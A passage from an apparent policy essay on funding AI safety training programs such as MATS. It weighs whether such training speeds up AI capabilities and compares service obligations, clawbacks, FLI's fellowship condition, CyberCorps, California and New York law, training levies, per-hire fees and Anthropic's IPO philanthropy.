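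Oliver Habryka thought this was plausible but not obvious. He argued that if capacity building is blamed for the labs, it should also get credit for everything else that followed from it. That includes a community with a long public record of taking AI risk seriously, which people now turn to for advice on what to do. He thought this might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI.

Bergal gave much the same answer. She doubted that the labs' founders had sped up AI enough to prevent much useful preparation. She thought that without the movement, people would be facing the same risks with less understanding of them. She also expected capacity building to speed up AI much less in future, because so many people with no interest in catastrophic risk now put money and effort into AI.

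That last point is the most useful one for a donor, who can't undo the founding of OpenAI but can decide whether to fund the next cohort. Counting harms and benefits equally broadly is also fair. But neither of them estimated how much time was lost because the labs were founded or what the movement's benefits were worth, so their answers don't settle whether the reader's charge is right. Bergal also runs grants for this kind of work, though she acknowledged that the work can do harm, for example by empowering people who make the field worse.

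Bergal and Habryka disagreed more about current programs. She expected most of them to add far more to safety than to capabilities. He thought some were predictably very good and others predictably very bad. His rough test was whether a program mostly sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, or to places where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on.

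By that test, a fellow who joins METR could count as a safety hire and one who joins OpenAI's safety team as a capabilities hire, even if they do similar research. Suppose one of the model's eight safety hires works at a lab, which fits the rough range for MATS, and we count her as a capabilities hire. The threshold for *h* then drops from 3.1 to about 2.1, assuming every safety hire is additional and *f* is still 0.2. Donors who agree with Habryka should therefore consider where safety staff work as well as what they work on.

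### When safety work itself does harm

Another commenter in the same thread objected to the 10:1 example for a different reason. Some alignment methods make today's models reliable but won't work on much more powerful ones. The commenter argued that if those methods mostly help labs move faster, the people who develop them should count as capabilities researchers.

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, makes a historical case for this in *What just happened?* (2026). One of his examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. A colleague argued that models would be more honest if they could look things up, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. One person close to the work described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Ngo writes that WebGPT was ChatGPT's direct predecessor and that ChatGPT inherited much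 of its code.

Ngo's other examples include Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. According to Ngo, DeepMind had paid little attention to large language models until Irving pushed for them, and in 2020 he helped start its first one. If Ngo is right, a single safety hire can speed up a lab more than many ordinary capabilities hires.

Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, has argued that the technique wasn't very important to ChatGPT, because training on good sample conversations would have had much the same effect. Ngo finds this hard to believe. He cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times larger. Christiano also argued that investing more in AI agents early on would slow later progress by leaving fewer easy gains. Ngo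 thinks safety researchers have used this kind of argument to justify speeding up almost everything that AI progress depends on.

Ngo chose these cases because they had large effects, so they don't show that a typical fellow's work does the same harm. Many fellows study evaluations or how to control models, and few will start anything like ChatGPT. But *f* is an average, and a few such projects could raise it a lot. It would exceed 1 if safety hires sped up capabilities more, on average, than capabilities hires did. In the table, with *a* = 0.25, raising *f* from 0.2 to 1 lowers the threshold from 0.77 to 0.22.

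Ngo doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he is more confident that people can't be trusted to do this kind of calculation about their own work. He compares doing so to investing in a bubble while planning to sell just before it bursts. A researcher who wants a job at Anthropic can easily persuade herself that *f* is low, and so can the staff of a program whose mentors work there. MATS could get a less biased estimate by showing a random sample of fellows' papers to capabilities researchers at several labs and asking which results they had used.

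## Could funders require trainees to serve outside industry or repay the money?

A donor who would rather the physicist work at METR than at Anthropic could write that preference into her funding agreement. Governments have long done this with doctors and cybersecurity students, and at least one AI safety funder attaches a similar condition to its fellowships. Such a condition can recover some money, but it is much less likely to keep people out of labs, because a lab can easily pay what a fellow owes.

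### Four ways to write the condition

The simplest version is a service obligation, in which the fellow promises to work in a specified kind of job for a fixed term, such as two years at a nonprofit, university or government body. Courts rarely force anyone to work, so the promise needs a financial penalty for breaking it.

One penalty is to turn the grant into a loan, which the fellow must repay in full if she doesn't complete the term. CyberCorps, a US government scholarship for cybersecurity students, works this way. So do federal TEACH Grants, for students who promise to teach a subject that is short of teachers at a school serving low-income families. Some teachers' grants became loans because of paperwork problems, even though they were doing the required work, so a charity that copied the design would need to run it carefully.

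A gentler design is a clawback that shrinks with each month of qualifying work. If the grant is *G* and the charity forgives it evenly over *T* months, then after *m* months the fellow owes

*G*(1 − *m*/*T*).

The charity could also ask trainees for a moral commitment with no legal force. This costs nothing to enforce and deters nobody from applying, but it probably works best on people who would have worked outside industry anyway.

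A charity could instead use an income-share contract, under which the fellow repays a percentage of her later income. It might take 10% of her earnings above $100,000 for three years. She would pay $25,000 a year on a salary of $350,000, the bottom of Anthropic's range for alignment research, and about $18,600 on $285,548, the bottom of METR's. The contract raises money but gives her little incentive to choose METR, unless the charity waives the payments for people who work outside industry.

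### How a lab could pay off the debt

Suppose the physicist receives $60,000, a little less than the combined stipends for MATS's main program and a six-month extension. The charity forgives it over 24 months, at $2,500 a month. She joins METR, and six months later Anthropic offers her a job. She has worked off $15,000 and still owes $45,000.

Anthropic could pay the $45,000 as a signing bonus, plus something for the tax on it. At $425,000 a year, the midpoint of Anthropic's salary range for alignment roles, $45,000 is about five and a half weeks' pay. She might not need the bonus, since Anthropic's range starts well above METR's.

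The clawback has then recovered $45,000 without keeping the researcher, so it has failed if the donor wanted her at METR. It is still a decent result for a donor whose only objection is that labs get their training free, because the sum is more than Kidd's $40,800 estimate of the cost of adding one fellow to MATS.

The repayment requirement could even make her less likely to leave the lab later. California lets employers reclaim a signing bonus from someone who quits within two years, if they meet certain conditions, such as reducing the debt in proportion to the time served. Anthropic could therefore give her a signing bonus to repay the charity, on the condition that she return part of it if she quit within two years. If she quit after six months, she would owe Anthropic $33,750.

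A grant that becomes a loan holds people for longer than a shrinking clawback because the debt doesn't fall as they serve. A fellow who leaves with one month left to serve would owe $60,000 under the loan and $2,500 under the clawback. But the loan is harsh on someone who has done 23 months of the work the donor wanted, and a lab could still afford to repay it.

### The Future of Life Institute's condition

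The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, has used a much more expensive condition for the Buterin fellowships, which pay for doctoral and postdoctoral research on AI existential safety. According to FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, fellows agree that if they join certain companies within two years of finishing, they will donate half of their gross pay each month, including half of any bonuses and stock options. The donations go to a charity that the fellow and FLI both accept.

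The condition covers companies that are racing to build AGI or superintelligence and aren't pushing for strong, binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The condition also applies to joining a safety team, because FLI thinks even that is "a net negative for humanity".

A fellow with a salary of $425,000 would give away $212,500 a year, leaving her with less than METR's lowest salary. Anthropic would have to pay her $850,000 for her to keep $425,000 after the donation, before tax. The table compares the designs for a fellow who takes the $425,000 job after working outside the labs, assuming a $60,000 grant in the first two cases.

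| Condition | Cost if she joins after 6 months | Cost if she joins after 23 months |
|---|---|---|
| Clawback that shrinks monthly | $45,000 | $2,500 |
| Grant that becomes a loan | $60,000, plus any interest | $60,000, plus any interest |
| Half of her pay, as in FLI's condition | $212,500 a year | $212,500 a year |
| Moral commitment | $0 | $0 |

A fellow can avoid FLI's condition by waiting two years. The condition sets no end date for the donations and no penalty for not making them, so in practice it may depend a good deal on the fellow's conscience. It also brings FLI no money directly, though FLI's stated aim is a research community free from financial conflicts of interest, not repayment.

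The postdoctoral fellowship has the same condition and an $80,000 annual stipend, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*. FLI lists 15 technical doctoral fellows and four postdoctoral ones, too few to show whether the condition affects fellows' career choices, even if we knew where all of them had gone. FLI took no applications in fall 2026 while it reassessed the program, according to its *Fellowships* page, but it didn't link the pause to the condition. MATS, which trains far more people, advertises no such condition, but we can't tell from that whether it considered one and rejected it.

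### Doctors who serve and doctors who stay

Most of the research on service obligations concerns doctors and nurses in places that have too few of them. For *Financial incentives for return of service in underserved areas*, Bärnighausen and Bloom (2009) searched 10,495 articles on schemes that pay health workers to serve in such places. They kept 43 studies, 34 of them about incentives in the United States, according to *Interventions for supporting nurse retention in rural and remote areas*. Seventeen reported whether participants stayed, but only seven assessed the schemes' effect on retention.

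A more recent review, *General practice workforce retention strategies*, found mixed results in five studies of family doctors who had received subsidized education in return for service. The three studies with a comparison group all found positive results, but each assessed a different program.

In one of these, Mathews and colleagues (2013) found that Canadian doctors with such funding were 3.2 times less likely to leave an underserved area during the repayment period. This large difference suggests that people tend to complete their term. It covers only the time when leaving would have cost them money, so it doesn't show whether they stay afterwards.

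Matsumoto and colleagues studied a Japanese scheme that pays for all of medical school in return for nine years' service in the student's home region. More participants settled in prefectures that were short of doctors. Those who chose primary care were also more likely to settle, with a ratio of 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 2.39). But that ratio seems to compare participants with one another, so it doesn't measure the obligation's effect.

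Donors to AI safety may care less than health ministries about what trainees do after their required service ends. A town needs a doctor for decades, but a donor who expects dangerous AI within three years would get most of what she wanted from a fellow who spent two of those years at METR and then left for OpenAI.

Doctors who accept an obligation may also differ from those who don't. *Designing financial-incentive programmes for return of medical service in underserved areas* (Bärnighausen and Bloom, 2009) distinguishes several ways a scheme can help. It can redirect people who would have trained anyway, train people who otherwise wouldn't have, or lengthen the service of people who would have served anyway. A high completion rate could accompany any of these effects, or occur even if the scheme changed nothing.

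A service obligation can increase the number of fellows who work outside the labs without keeping anyone out of a lab. Suppose 60 of 100 fellows would take outside jobs with no obligation. A charity then adds one, and ten people who wanted lab jobs withdraw and are replaced by ten who already wanted outside jobs. The number in outside jobs rises to 70 because the charity has selected different people, which may be worthwhile, but nobody has changed their plans.

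A charity could use a lottery to separate the obligation's effect on who applies from its effect on which jobs trainees take. All applicants would know about the obligation and sign it, and the charity would then release half of them at random. If 70% of those still bound took jobs outside industry and 65% of those released did too, the obligation would account for only about five percentage points. Nobody would be worse off than she had agreed to be. Measuring an effect that small would probably take several cohorts.

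### CyberCorps when the jobs disappeared

The CyberCorps scholarship pays for up to three years of study. Graduates must then work in government cybersecurity, or a closely related job, for as long as they held the scholarship. They have 18 months to start and five years to finish. Those who don't complete the service must repay the money, or it becomes a federal loan with interest from the date of the award.

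This worked well for most of the program's history. The National Science Foundation's *CyberCorps® Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026) gives a placement rate of 95.3%, or 4,724 of 4,959 graduates. Of those who first found work between 2015 and October 2025, more than 80% did so within about six months of graduating. Only 293 of the 6,146 people who had ever held a scholarship were in repayment, and 123 of those 293 had never graduated.

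However, the 95.3% appears to leave out 410 graduates who were still looking for a job and whose 18 months had not run out. Counting them as unplaced lowers the rate to 88%. That is a bit unfair to the program, since many of them may find a job in time, but it shows how quickly placement had worsened by October 2025.

Agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services had begun withdrawing job offers that February, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025). One student expected to owe $150,000 on top of more than $100,000 in earlier student debt. The student still cared about protecting infrastructure but never wanted to work for the government again. About 250 scholars organized privately, and many sought legal help to get out of their agreements.

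Some trainees considered better-paid private jobs to repay the money. The obligation was meant to bring people into government, but once the government stopped hiring, the debt gave them a reason to go to industry. Administrators advised them to "get creative" in their search and reminded them that jobs with government contractors didn't count toward the obligation.

In November 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which helps run the program, planned a mass extension of the deadlines, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025). The following April, the federal cybersecurity agency told applicants it was canceling its summer internships for CyberCorps students. For some, this was the second year of disruption, according to CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*.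 OPM was confident at the time that it would place nearly everyone eligible within a couple of months. In August, it set a goal for at least a third of the government's external hires to be early in their careers, according to Newhouse (2026), in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*. That goal should help CyberCorps students, but it doesn't guarantee them jobs.

In a survey of 440 CyberCorps graduates who had finished their service one to eight years earlier, 48% had stayed in their first position for less than three years. That figure includes people who moved to another position at the same agency, so the share who left government must be lower, but we don't know by how much.

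The program began shifting to AI in 2020 and is now called CyberAICorps. It covers the security of AI systems as well as the use of AI in cybersecurity. So the US government already requires public service from some people labs might want to hire for security work.

A charity could do less than OPM to find jobs for its fellows, because it can't tell government agencies or other nonprofits to hire them. Nearly twice as many people are expected to train as research fellows in 2026 as worked full time on AI risk in 2025, including at labs. Many fellows do several programs or go back to university, so they wouldn't need 2,000 new jobs. But if every program required service outside industry at once, many fellows would have nowhere to serve.

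### What California and New York allow

MATS is based partly in Berkeley, so California law matters most. California's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025), or AB 692, applies to contracts signed from January 1, 2026. It bans terms that require a worker to pay an employer or training provider, or let either start collecting a debt from her, if her job with "a specific employer" ends. It also bans terms that charge her a penalty for leaving.

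AB 692 can apply to a charity that doesn't employ the fellow. The law's definition of a training provider doesn't require any connection to an employer, and its definition of a worker includes someone in a skills training program. MATS and its fellows probably fit these definitions.

It is less clear whether the ban covers a fellowship agreement. The ban applies to employment contracts and to contracts that someone must sign as a condition of employment or of a "work relationship", which AB 692 doesn't define. A fellow who works 40 hours a week under a mentor could argue that she is in a work relationship. MATS could answer that it is training her, and that the law's definition of a worker lists training programs separately from work relationships.

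The wording of the condition also matters. If the physicist must repay $60,000 when she leaves METR within 24 months, the debt depends on a specific employer, and a court applying AB 692 would probably find the term void. If she must repay unless she completes 24 months at any mix of outside organizations, the charity has a better argument, because she could leave METR for a university and owe nothing. But leaving METR for Anthropic would still trigger repayment, and a court might treat the term the same way even though the contract never mentioned METR.

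FLI's condition applies when a fellow starts a job, not when she leaves one, and the money goes to another charity, so it looks further from what AB 692 bans. But an older and broader California rule voids contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business. A fellow who faced losing half her pay for joining OpenAI could argue that the condition is such a restraint. She might not win, but a charity would want a lawyer's opinion before relying on the condition.

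The exceptions in AB 692 don't help MATS much. One covers loan forgiveness by government agencies. Another covers tuition for a degree from an accredited institution, but MATS doesn't award degrees. Anyone who violates AB 692 owes each worker their actual losses or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If a cohort of 120 had all signed such a contract in California, the damages would be at least $600,000.

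New York's Trapped at Work Act is less of a problem because an amendment in February 2026 narrowed it to employees. Mondaq's *New York State Trapped At Work Act Amended And Effective Date Delayed* gives the new definition as anyone "employed for hire by an employer in any employment." The version signed in December 2025 might well have covered training charities, since it defined employers to include entities that provide training to workers, and workers to include interns and volunteers, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York State Enacts ‘Trapped at Work Act’* (2025).

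With some exceptions, the amended law bars employers from requiring employees, as a condition of employment, to repay money if they leave before a set date, according to Littler's *New York Enacts Chapter Amendment*. The law therefore probably doesn't cover a charity that does not employ its trainees. It might cover a charity that collects the debt on an employer's behalf, because it also applies to payments to an employer's agent or assignee, according to Reed Smith's *New York amends the Trapped at Work Act to clarify employers’ obligations*. A court could also decide that a trainee was an employee, even if her agreement described her as a fellow.

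The amended law isn't in force yet, and lawyers disagree about when it takes effect. Reed Smith gives December 19, 2026, while Jackson Lewis' *NY Trapped at Work Act’s Narrowed Scope + Delay* gives February 13, 2027. The amendment also exempts agreements to repay bonuses, so in New York too a lab could give a fellow a bonus to pay off her debt and require her to repay it if she leaves.

### Whom would the condition put off?

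MATS accepts well under a tenth of its applicants, so it would still fill its places if some people refused to sign a service obligation. But the obligation could put off the wrong people. A fellow who is certain that Anthropic wants her has little to fear from a $60,000 debt, because Anthropic can pay it. The debt is most frightening for someone without savings who isn't sure that anybody will hire her, or who might decide after a year that research doesn't suit her.

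Some applicants who want to work at a lab would choose Anthropic's own fellowship instead, since it pays far more than MATS. A donor who worries mainly about subsidizing industry would welcome this, because Anthropic would be paying for the training itself. But it would be a loss to a donor who values the outside mentors and research topics at MATS, particularly if the applicant might have changed her mind there and joined METR.

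### Which jobs would count?

A charity would also have to decide which jobs satisfy the obligation. METR and a government institute are easy cases. A for-profit company such as Goodfire is harder to classify. An independent researcher living on a grant has no employer to certify her work, and a founder may spend a year raising money before doing any research. CyberCorps, which has had to make similar decisions, accepts jobs at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, but not at ordinary contractors.

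Even a sensible list of qualifying employers can fail to achieve what a donor wants. Epoch AI would surely have been on most lists in 2022, when Tamay Besiroglu co-founded it. He could have completed a 24-month obligation there and still left in 2025 to start Mechanize without owing any repayment.

A charity can avoid much of this by doing what FLI does and listing the jobs that break the condition instead of those that satisfy it. A fellow who can't find work, goes back to physics or starts a nonprofit then owes nothing, which avoids the problem CyberCorps graduates faced in 2025. Someone must still judge which companies belong on FLI's list, because a company that began to push for binding regulation could argue that it no longer does. This approach also carries a legal risk, because the more clearly a contract penalizes work at particular companies, the more it resembles the restraint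 on a profession that California's older rule forbids.

### Paying people after they serve

Some health programs avoid debts to the charity by paying people as they serve. In a loan repayment program, the funder pays off part of a health worker's student debt after each period of service. The US National Health Service Corps has one for students training in primary care, described in its *NHSC Students to Service Loan Repayment Program*.

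A charity could similarly pay its alumni $2,500 for every month of outside work, for up to 24 months. After six months, the physicist would have $45,000 left to earn, so leaving for Anthropic would cost her as much as under the clawback, but she would never owe anything. A fellow who couldn't find an outside job would miss the bonus without going into debt, and there would be no repayment term for AB 692 to ban.

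The drawback is that most of the money would go to people who would have taken outside jobs anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of 100 fellows would have done so and the bonus persuaded five more. The charity would spend $3.9 million, or $780,000 for each person it kept out of a lab or another job. The bonus would be worth the money only if it changed many fellows' decisions. At $30,000 a year it probably wouldn't, since it covers less than half of the gap between the lowest salaries at METR and Anthropic, and a much smaller part of the gap between Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

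## Could labs be made to pay for the training they benefit from?

Service obligations and bonuses are meant to change what the trainee does, but the lab that hires her has far more money. A government could instead impose a training levy on the labs. Under such a levy, every employer in an industry must pay towards training across that industry, and those that train people get money back.

Suppose a levy requires two labs to each pay $1 million a year into a fund. The first lab spends $2 million training researchers, and the second trains nobody but hires half of them. The fund reimburses the first lab's $2 million, so each lab ends up paying $1 million, whereas without the levy the first lab would bear the whole cost. This deals with Stevens's worry that firms train too few people when others can hire them away. If a charity does the training, the fund can pay the $2 million to the charity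 instead.

### How the UK and Singapore charge employers

The UK has had an apprenticeship levy since 2017. Employers pay 0.5% of their annual pay bill above £3 million, according to HR Grapevine's *Growth and Skills Levy* (2026), so an employer with a pay bill of £10 million owes £35,000 a year. The tax authority collects the money monthly and credits it to an account that the employer can spend only on training and assessment, according to Loughborough University's *Apprenticeship funding explained*. Unspent money eventually returns to the Treasury to support apprenticeships at smaller businesses.

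The government is now turning this into a Growth and Skills Levy, which also covers some shorter courses. Under the *Growth and Skills Levy reforms* of August 2026, employers have 12 months instead of 24 to spend new money, and the government no longer adds 10% to their accounts. An employer that has emptied its account must pay 25% of the cost of training a new apprentice aged 25 or over, up from 5%. One critic told FE Week that many large employers need more than a year to set up a program, and that the changes might leave more of the levy unspent.

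Each British employer mostly gets its own money back, so little of it moves from firms that hire trained people to firms that train them. Singapore's Skills Development Levy moves more, because it goes into a common fund that subsidizes courses. The levy is 0.25% of each worker's monthly pay, up to S$11.25, so an employer pays S$135 a year for a researcher on S$500,000, the same as for an office worker on S$60,000. A lab the size of Anthropic, with 5,300 employees, would pay only about S$715,000 a year. A levy meant to cover the cost of training AI researchers couldn't have such a low cap.

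### What British employers did with the money

It is hard to tell whether the British levy led to more training. Apprenticeship numbers have fallen by 34% since 2015–16, which was before the levy began, and only half of apprentices finish, according to the Learning and Work Institute's *Flex and match* (2025). But the levy may not have caused the fall. London Economics' *Exploring trends in apprenticeship training around the introduction of the apprenticeship levy* (2020) found that large employers, which are more likely to pay the levy, cut apprenticeships less than small ones did. Quality standards and the funding system were also changing at the time.

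There is more agreement that employers relabeled training they already provided. The CIPD, the professional body for human resources managers, predicted this in 2016, a year before the levy took effect. CIPD's *Apprenticeship levy* cites later reports by the government's auditors and school inspectors as evidence that the prediction was right. FM Business Daily's *New research highlights need to reclaim apprenticeships for young people* (2024) reports that the CIPD then surveyed more than 2,000 organizations and found that the levy was encouraging employers to relabel training for existing staff as apprenticeships. The think tank EDSK reported that 46% of apprentices had worked for their employer for at least six months before starting their apprenticeship. Some of them may have learned things their employer would not otherwise have taught, so the share of relabeled training is probably lower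 than 46%.

Much of the money also went on training people who were already well qualified. In 2023–24, employers spent £430 million of it on apprenticeships for people with degrees, according to the Fabian Society's *Levying Up* (2025). The Social Market Foundation's *Saving apprenticeships* (2025) argues that large companies' spending on their own staff left less for small firms that wanted to take on new apprentices.

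This was a serious failing in the UK, where people expected apprenticeships to help young people find work. It would matter less in AI safety, where most fellows already have degrees. Relabeling would be a bigger concern, because at least one lab already has a large program it could relabel.

### A levy on frontier labs

If frontier labs had a combined payroll of $5 billion, a purely illustrative figure, a 0.5% levy would raise $25 million a year. That would have covered the $20.9 million that MATS received in 2025. But Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team alone gave away $150 million that year, and replacing that would take a 3% levy. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Most of that isn't for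 training, but a $25 million levy wouldn't change the field's finances much.

A levy under British rules might raise almost nothing for outside programs. Anthropic's own fellowship has cost roughly $25 million in under two years, so Anthropic could claim back much of its levy for a program it already runs. A government that wanted labs to support independent training would have to put the money in a common fund, as Singapore does.

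Donors might then give less. If Coefficient Giving cut its training grants by $25 million, labs would be paying part of the cost, but programs would train no more people than before. That would satisfy people who object to subsidizing industry but not those who want more safety researchers.

Payroll is also a poor way to pick out frontier labs. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, most of whose staff don't work on frontier models. If the levy covered only DeepMind, Alphabet could move people to other parts of the company. A threshold as low as the UK's would probably also apply to METR, because its few dozen staff are so well paid. And a levy on salaries alone would miss the shares that make up a large part of many researchers' pay.

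Somebody would have to decide what counts as safety training. In the UK, the government decides which training its apprenticeship levy funds, and it can change the rules. In 2024 it announced that businesses would have to fund more of their master's-level apprenticeships outside the levy, according to Skills England's *Evidence on defunding of level 7 apprenticeships* (2026). Safety training is harder to identify than a master's-level course, because a week of reinforcement learning at ARENA prepares people for both safety and capabilities work. Labs know the subject best, but they would also gain most from a loose definition. Judging a program by who runs it and where its alumni go would probably be easier than judging it by its syllabus.

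Proposals to charge AI developers have mostly had purposes other than paying to train researchers. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, but the companies would have kept control of that money. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a new state agency charge developers fees to cover its own regulatory costs, not researcher training. But the bill identified developers partly by how much computing power they used to train a model, which picks out frontier labs much better than payroll does.

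### A fee for each hire

Labs could also pay voluntarily, for example by giving the training program a fee for each fellow they hire. Recruitment agencies commonly charge employers around a fifth of a new hire's first-year salary. At the $425,000 salary midpoint for alignment work at Anthropic, that would be $85,000, about twice Kidd's figure for the marginal cost of a MATS fellow and somewhat less than the rough average cost of $104,000 per fellow.

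The fee would recover the same money as a clawback, but from the lab, so the fellow wouldn't go into debt. It wouldn't fund the whole program. If 30 of the roughly 200 fellows MATS took each year joined labs, the fee would raise $2.55 million, or about 12% of the donations MATS received in 2025. Replacing all of those donations would require a fee of nearly $700,000 per hire.

A lab has no obvious reason to agree to pay MATS for the fellows it hires. MATS could refuse to accept mentors from labs that didn't pay, but it needs those mentors, and a lab could have them mentor in its own fellowship instead. The fee would also give MATS a financial incentive to favor labs, since it would earn $85,000 when a fellow joined Anthropic and nothing when she went to a university that couldn't afford to pay. MATS could avoid this by sending the fees to a fund that supports other programs, but then it would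 have less reason to collect them.

### What labs have given so far

Labs have given little to the independent programs whose finances are public. MATS has received about $255,000 in model credits from labs and no cash, though the time of the labs' mentors is probably worth much more.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the four companies and from philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn. The fund supports independent research, particularly on testing models for dangerous capabilities, so any training it pays for is a by-product. The initial sum was about half of what MATS alone received in 2025.

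### Anthropic's listing, and the money that hasn't arrived

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could lead to sums far larger than these. Most of the money so far consists of shares and promises, which *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sorts by how firm they are.

| Source | Position in late November 2026 | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Holds the shares, but has no timetable for giving money away | $74 billion at $87.64 a share |
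| Employees' pledges | Most holders can't yet sell or give the shares | $23 billion at $95 a share |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | Depends on the pledges | $53 billion at $95 a share |
| Founders' pledges | Not legally binding | $112 billion at $83 a share |

Anthropic has contributed 5% of its shares to the Public Benefit Fund, which it wholly owns. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their own shares, but the company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders may also have to wait up to a year to sell, and the share price changes quickly. Fortune reported that by December 4 the shares were about 45% above the $83 offer price, which would make the fund's stake worth about $102 billion.

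Much of the employees' money will probably go first into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Donors usually get a tax deduction when they contribute, before any grants are made. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* estimated that this money would arrive in about the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest, because most staff can't sell their shares for up to 180 days after the listing. That estimate excludes anything they gave from earlier private share sales. Donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money could stay there for years.

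*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the head of a company that runs such funds expects AI workers to give quickly because they can already see the effects of AI. That is plausible, though he earns his living from these accounts. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, warns that so much money is hard to use well.

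Anthropic's largest recent charitable commitments aren't for training safety researchers. It has promised $50 million to a donor-advised fund for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits, and the first $500,000 went to four local causes, including a food bank and a toy program. According to Canelakes, it has also committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million to Claude Corps, a fellowship that places early-career people in charities to help those charities adopt AI. So Anthropic is willing to fund large-scale training outside the company, but so far it has chosen training that helps people use its product.

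### Would gifts repay the subsidy?

In the earlier example, labs gain $18,000 for every fellow that donors train. For all 631 MATS alumni, that comes to about $11.4 million. The example is invented and leaves out any effect on pay across the field, but even if the estimate is ten times too low, Anthropic's fund holds hundreds of times as much. A very small part of that money would repay what labs have gained from MATS.

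However, the fund and the employees can choose where the money goes. Pollard reports that charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are hoping for some of it. A gift to one of them might do more good than another fellowship, but it would not reduce what safety donors spend on training. Anthropic's gifts also would not repay anything that OpenAI or Google had gained.

Anthropic's match of an employee's donation comes closer to a payment by the lab than the donation itself does. An employee who gives away her shares bears the cost, along with taxpayers if she gets a deduction, while Anthropic's shareholders pay for the match. Weinberg describes the cost to shareholders in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

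Still, a former fellow who gives to her old program is returning part of a benefit she received, and the economics suggests that fellows may get more of the gain than labs do. Anthropic matches longer-serving staff three to one, so a $25,000 gift of shares becomes $100,000, about the average cost of one MATS fellow. For newer staff, the match is one to one, and the same gift becomes $50,000. Manifund's *Proposal* (2025) used a $100,000 gift to MATS as its example of how Anthropic employees could donate before they could sell their shares. Outside donors would supply the cash and take on the financial interest in the shares, but Anthropic was not very receptive.

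Dustin Moskovitz, the field's largest donor, was also an early investor in Anthropic. He and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally (Pollard). If MATS alumni make Anthropic more valuable, some of that gain will go to charity through the stake, and perhaps eventually back into training.

### Who would choose the topics and mentors?

A program that depends on lab money can change what it does without instructions from the lab. Suppose MATS has to choose between two mentors for its last place. One works on interpretability at Anthropic, and the other wants governments to stop Anthropic from training larger models. If Anthropic employees supply half the budget, choosing the first is safer for its funding. The donors may also sincerely prefer technical research, since people who think alignment is solvable at a lab are more likely to work at one.

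*Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* raises the concern that charities will become less honest to attract donations from Anthropic staff. It also notes that each charity gains by pitching to staff directly, so hundreds of charities may hire fundraisers who mostly compete with one another. A training program seeking their donations might well be slow to publish how many of its alumni had moved to capabilities work.

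Money from several hundred Anthropic employees with different opinions could at least make MATS less dependent on Coefficient Giving. But these donors would all become poorer at once if Anthropic's shares fell. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues that outside scrutiny of frontier labs is coming to depend on the labs' valuations. A program can reduce this dependence by selling donated shares promptly and keeping enough cash to cover a year or two of costs.

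Pooling the money would reduce any one donor's influence. Several labs, their employees and unconnected donors could pay into a fund that made three-year grants, so that a lab couldn't withdraw its support after an embarrassing paper. But a fund supported only by labs would still depend on the industry. Capping the share of a program's budget that comes from labs and their staff would reduce that dependence. Under a 20% cap, MATS could have taken about $4 million from them in 2025.

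An independent board would then choose the grants, and programs would choose their own mentors. Board members shouldn't work for a lab or own shares in one, which rules out many of the most experienced people in the field. Some of the rest will have close friends at labs or hope to work there. The board could include people from universities and government who know less about AI safety but are harder to influence. It could also ask lab researchers for technical advice without giving them a vote.

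The funding agreement also shouldn't give the lab special rights tied to hiring. A lab that pays for 20 places shouldn't get the first chance to hire the fellows, see their mentors' private assessments before other employers do, or receive a refund if a fellow joins METR. Labs might give less on these terms, but a donation that buys early access to recruits is mostly a recruitment expense.

METR goes further and refuses any money from labs or their staff. This makes sense for an organization that publicly judges the labs, and it would suit a program that trained people specifically to do such work. A general fellowship can probably accept some lab money if it publishes the amounts and shows each year how its topics and mentors have changed.

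## Do funded professorships and doctorates keep researchers out of industry?

Donors who can't bind their trainees by contract or charge the labs that hire them can still pay researchers to work at a university. A doctoral fellowship keeps someone out of industry for about five years, but most new AI PhD graduates then take industry jobs, and the degree makes them easier to hire. A faculty post can last for decades, and if its first holder leaves for a lab, someone else can fill it. The professor can also supervise students, though many of them may go into industry too.

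### Where new AI doctorates go

In 2004, 21% of people with new AI doctorates in North America went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. The share peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A chart in the same report gives 62.75% for 2024 because its total also includes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in other work.

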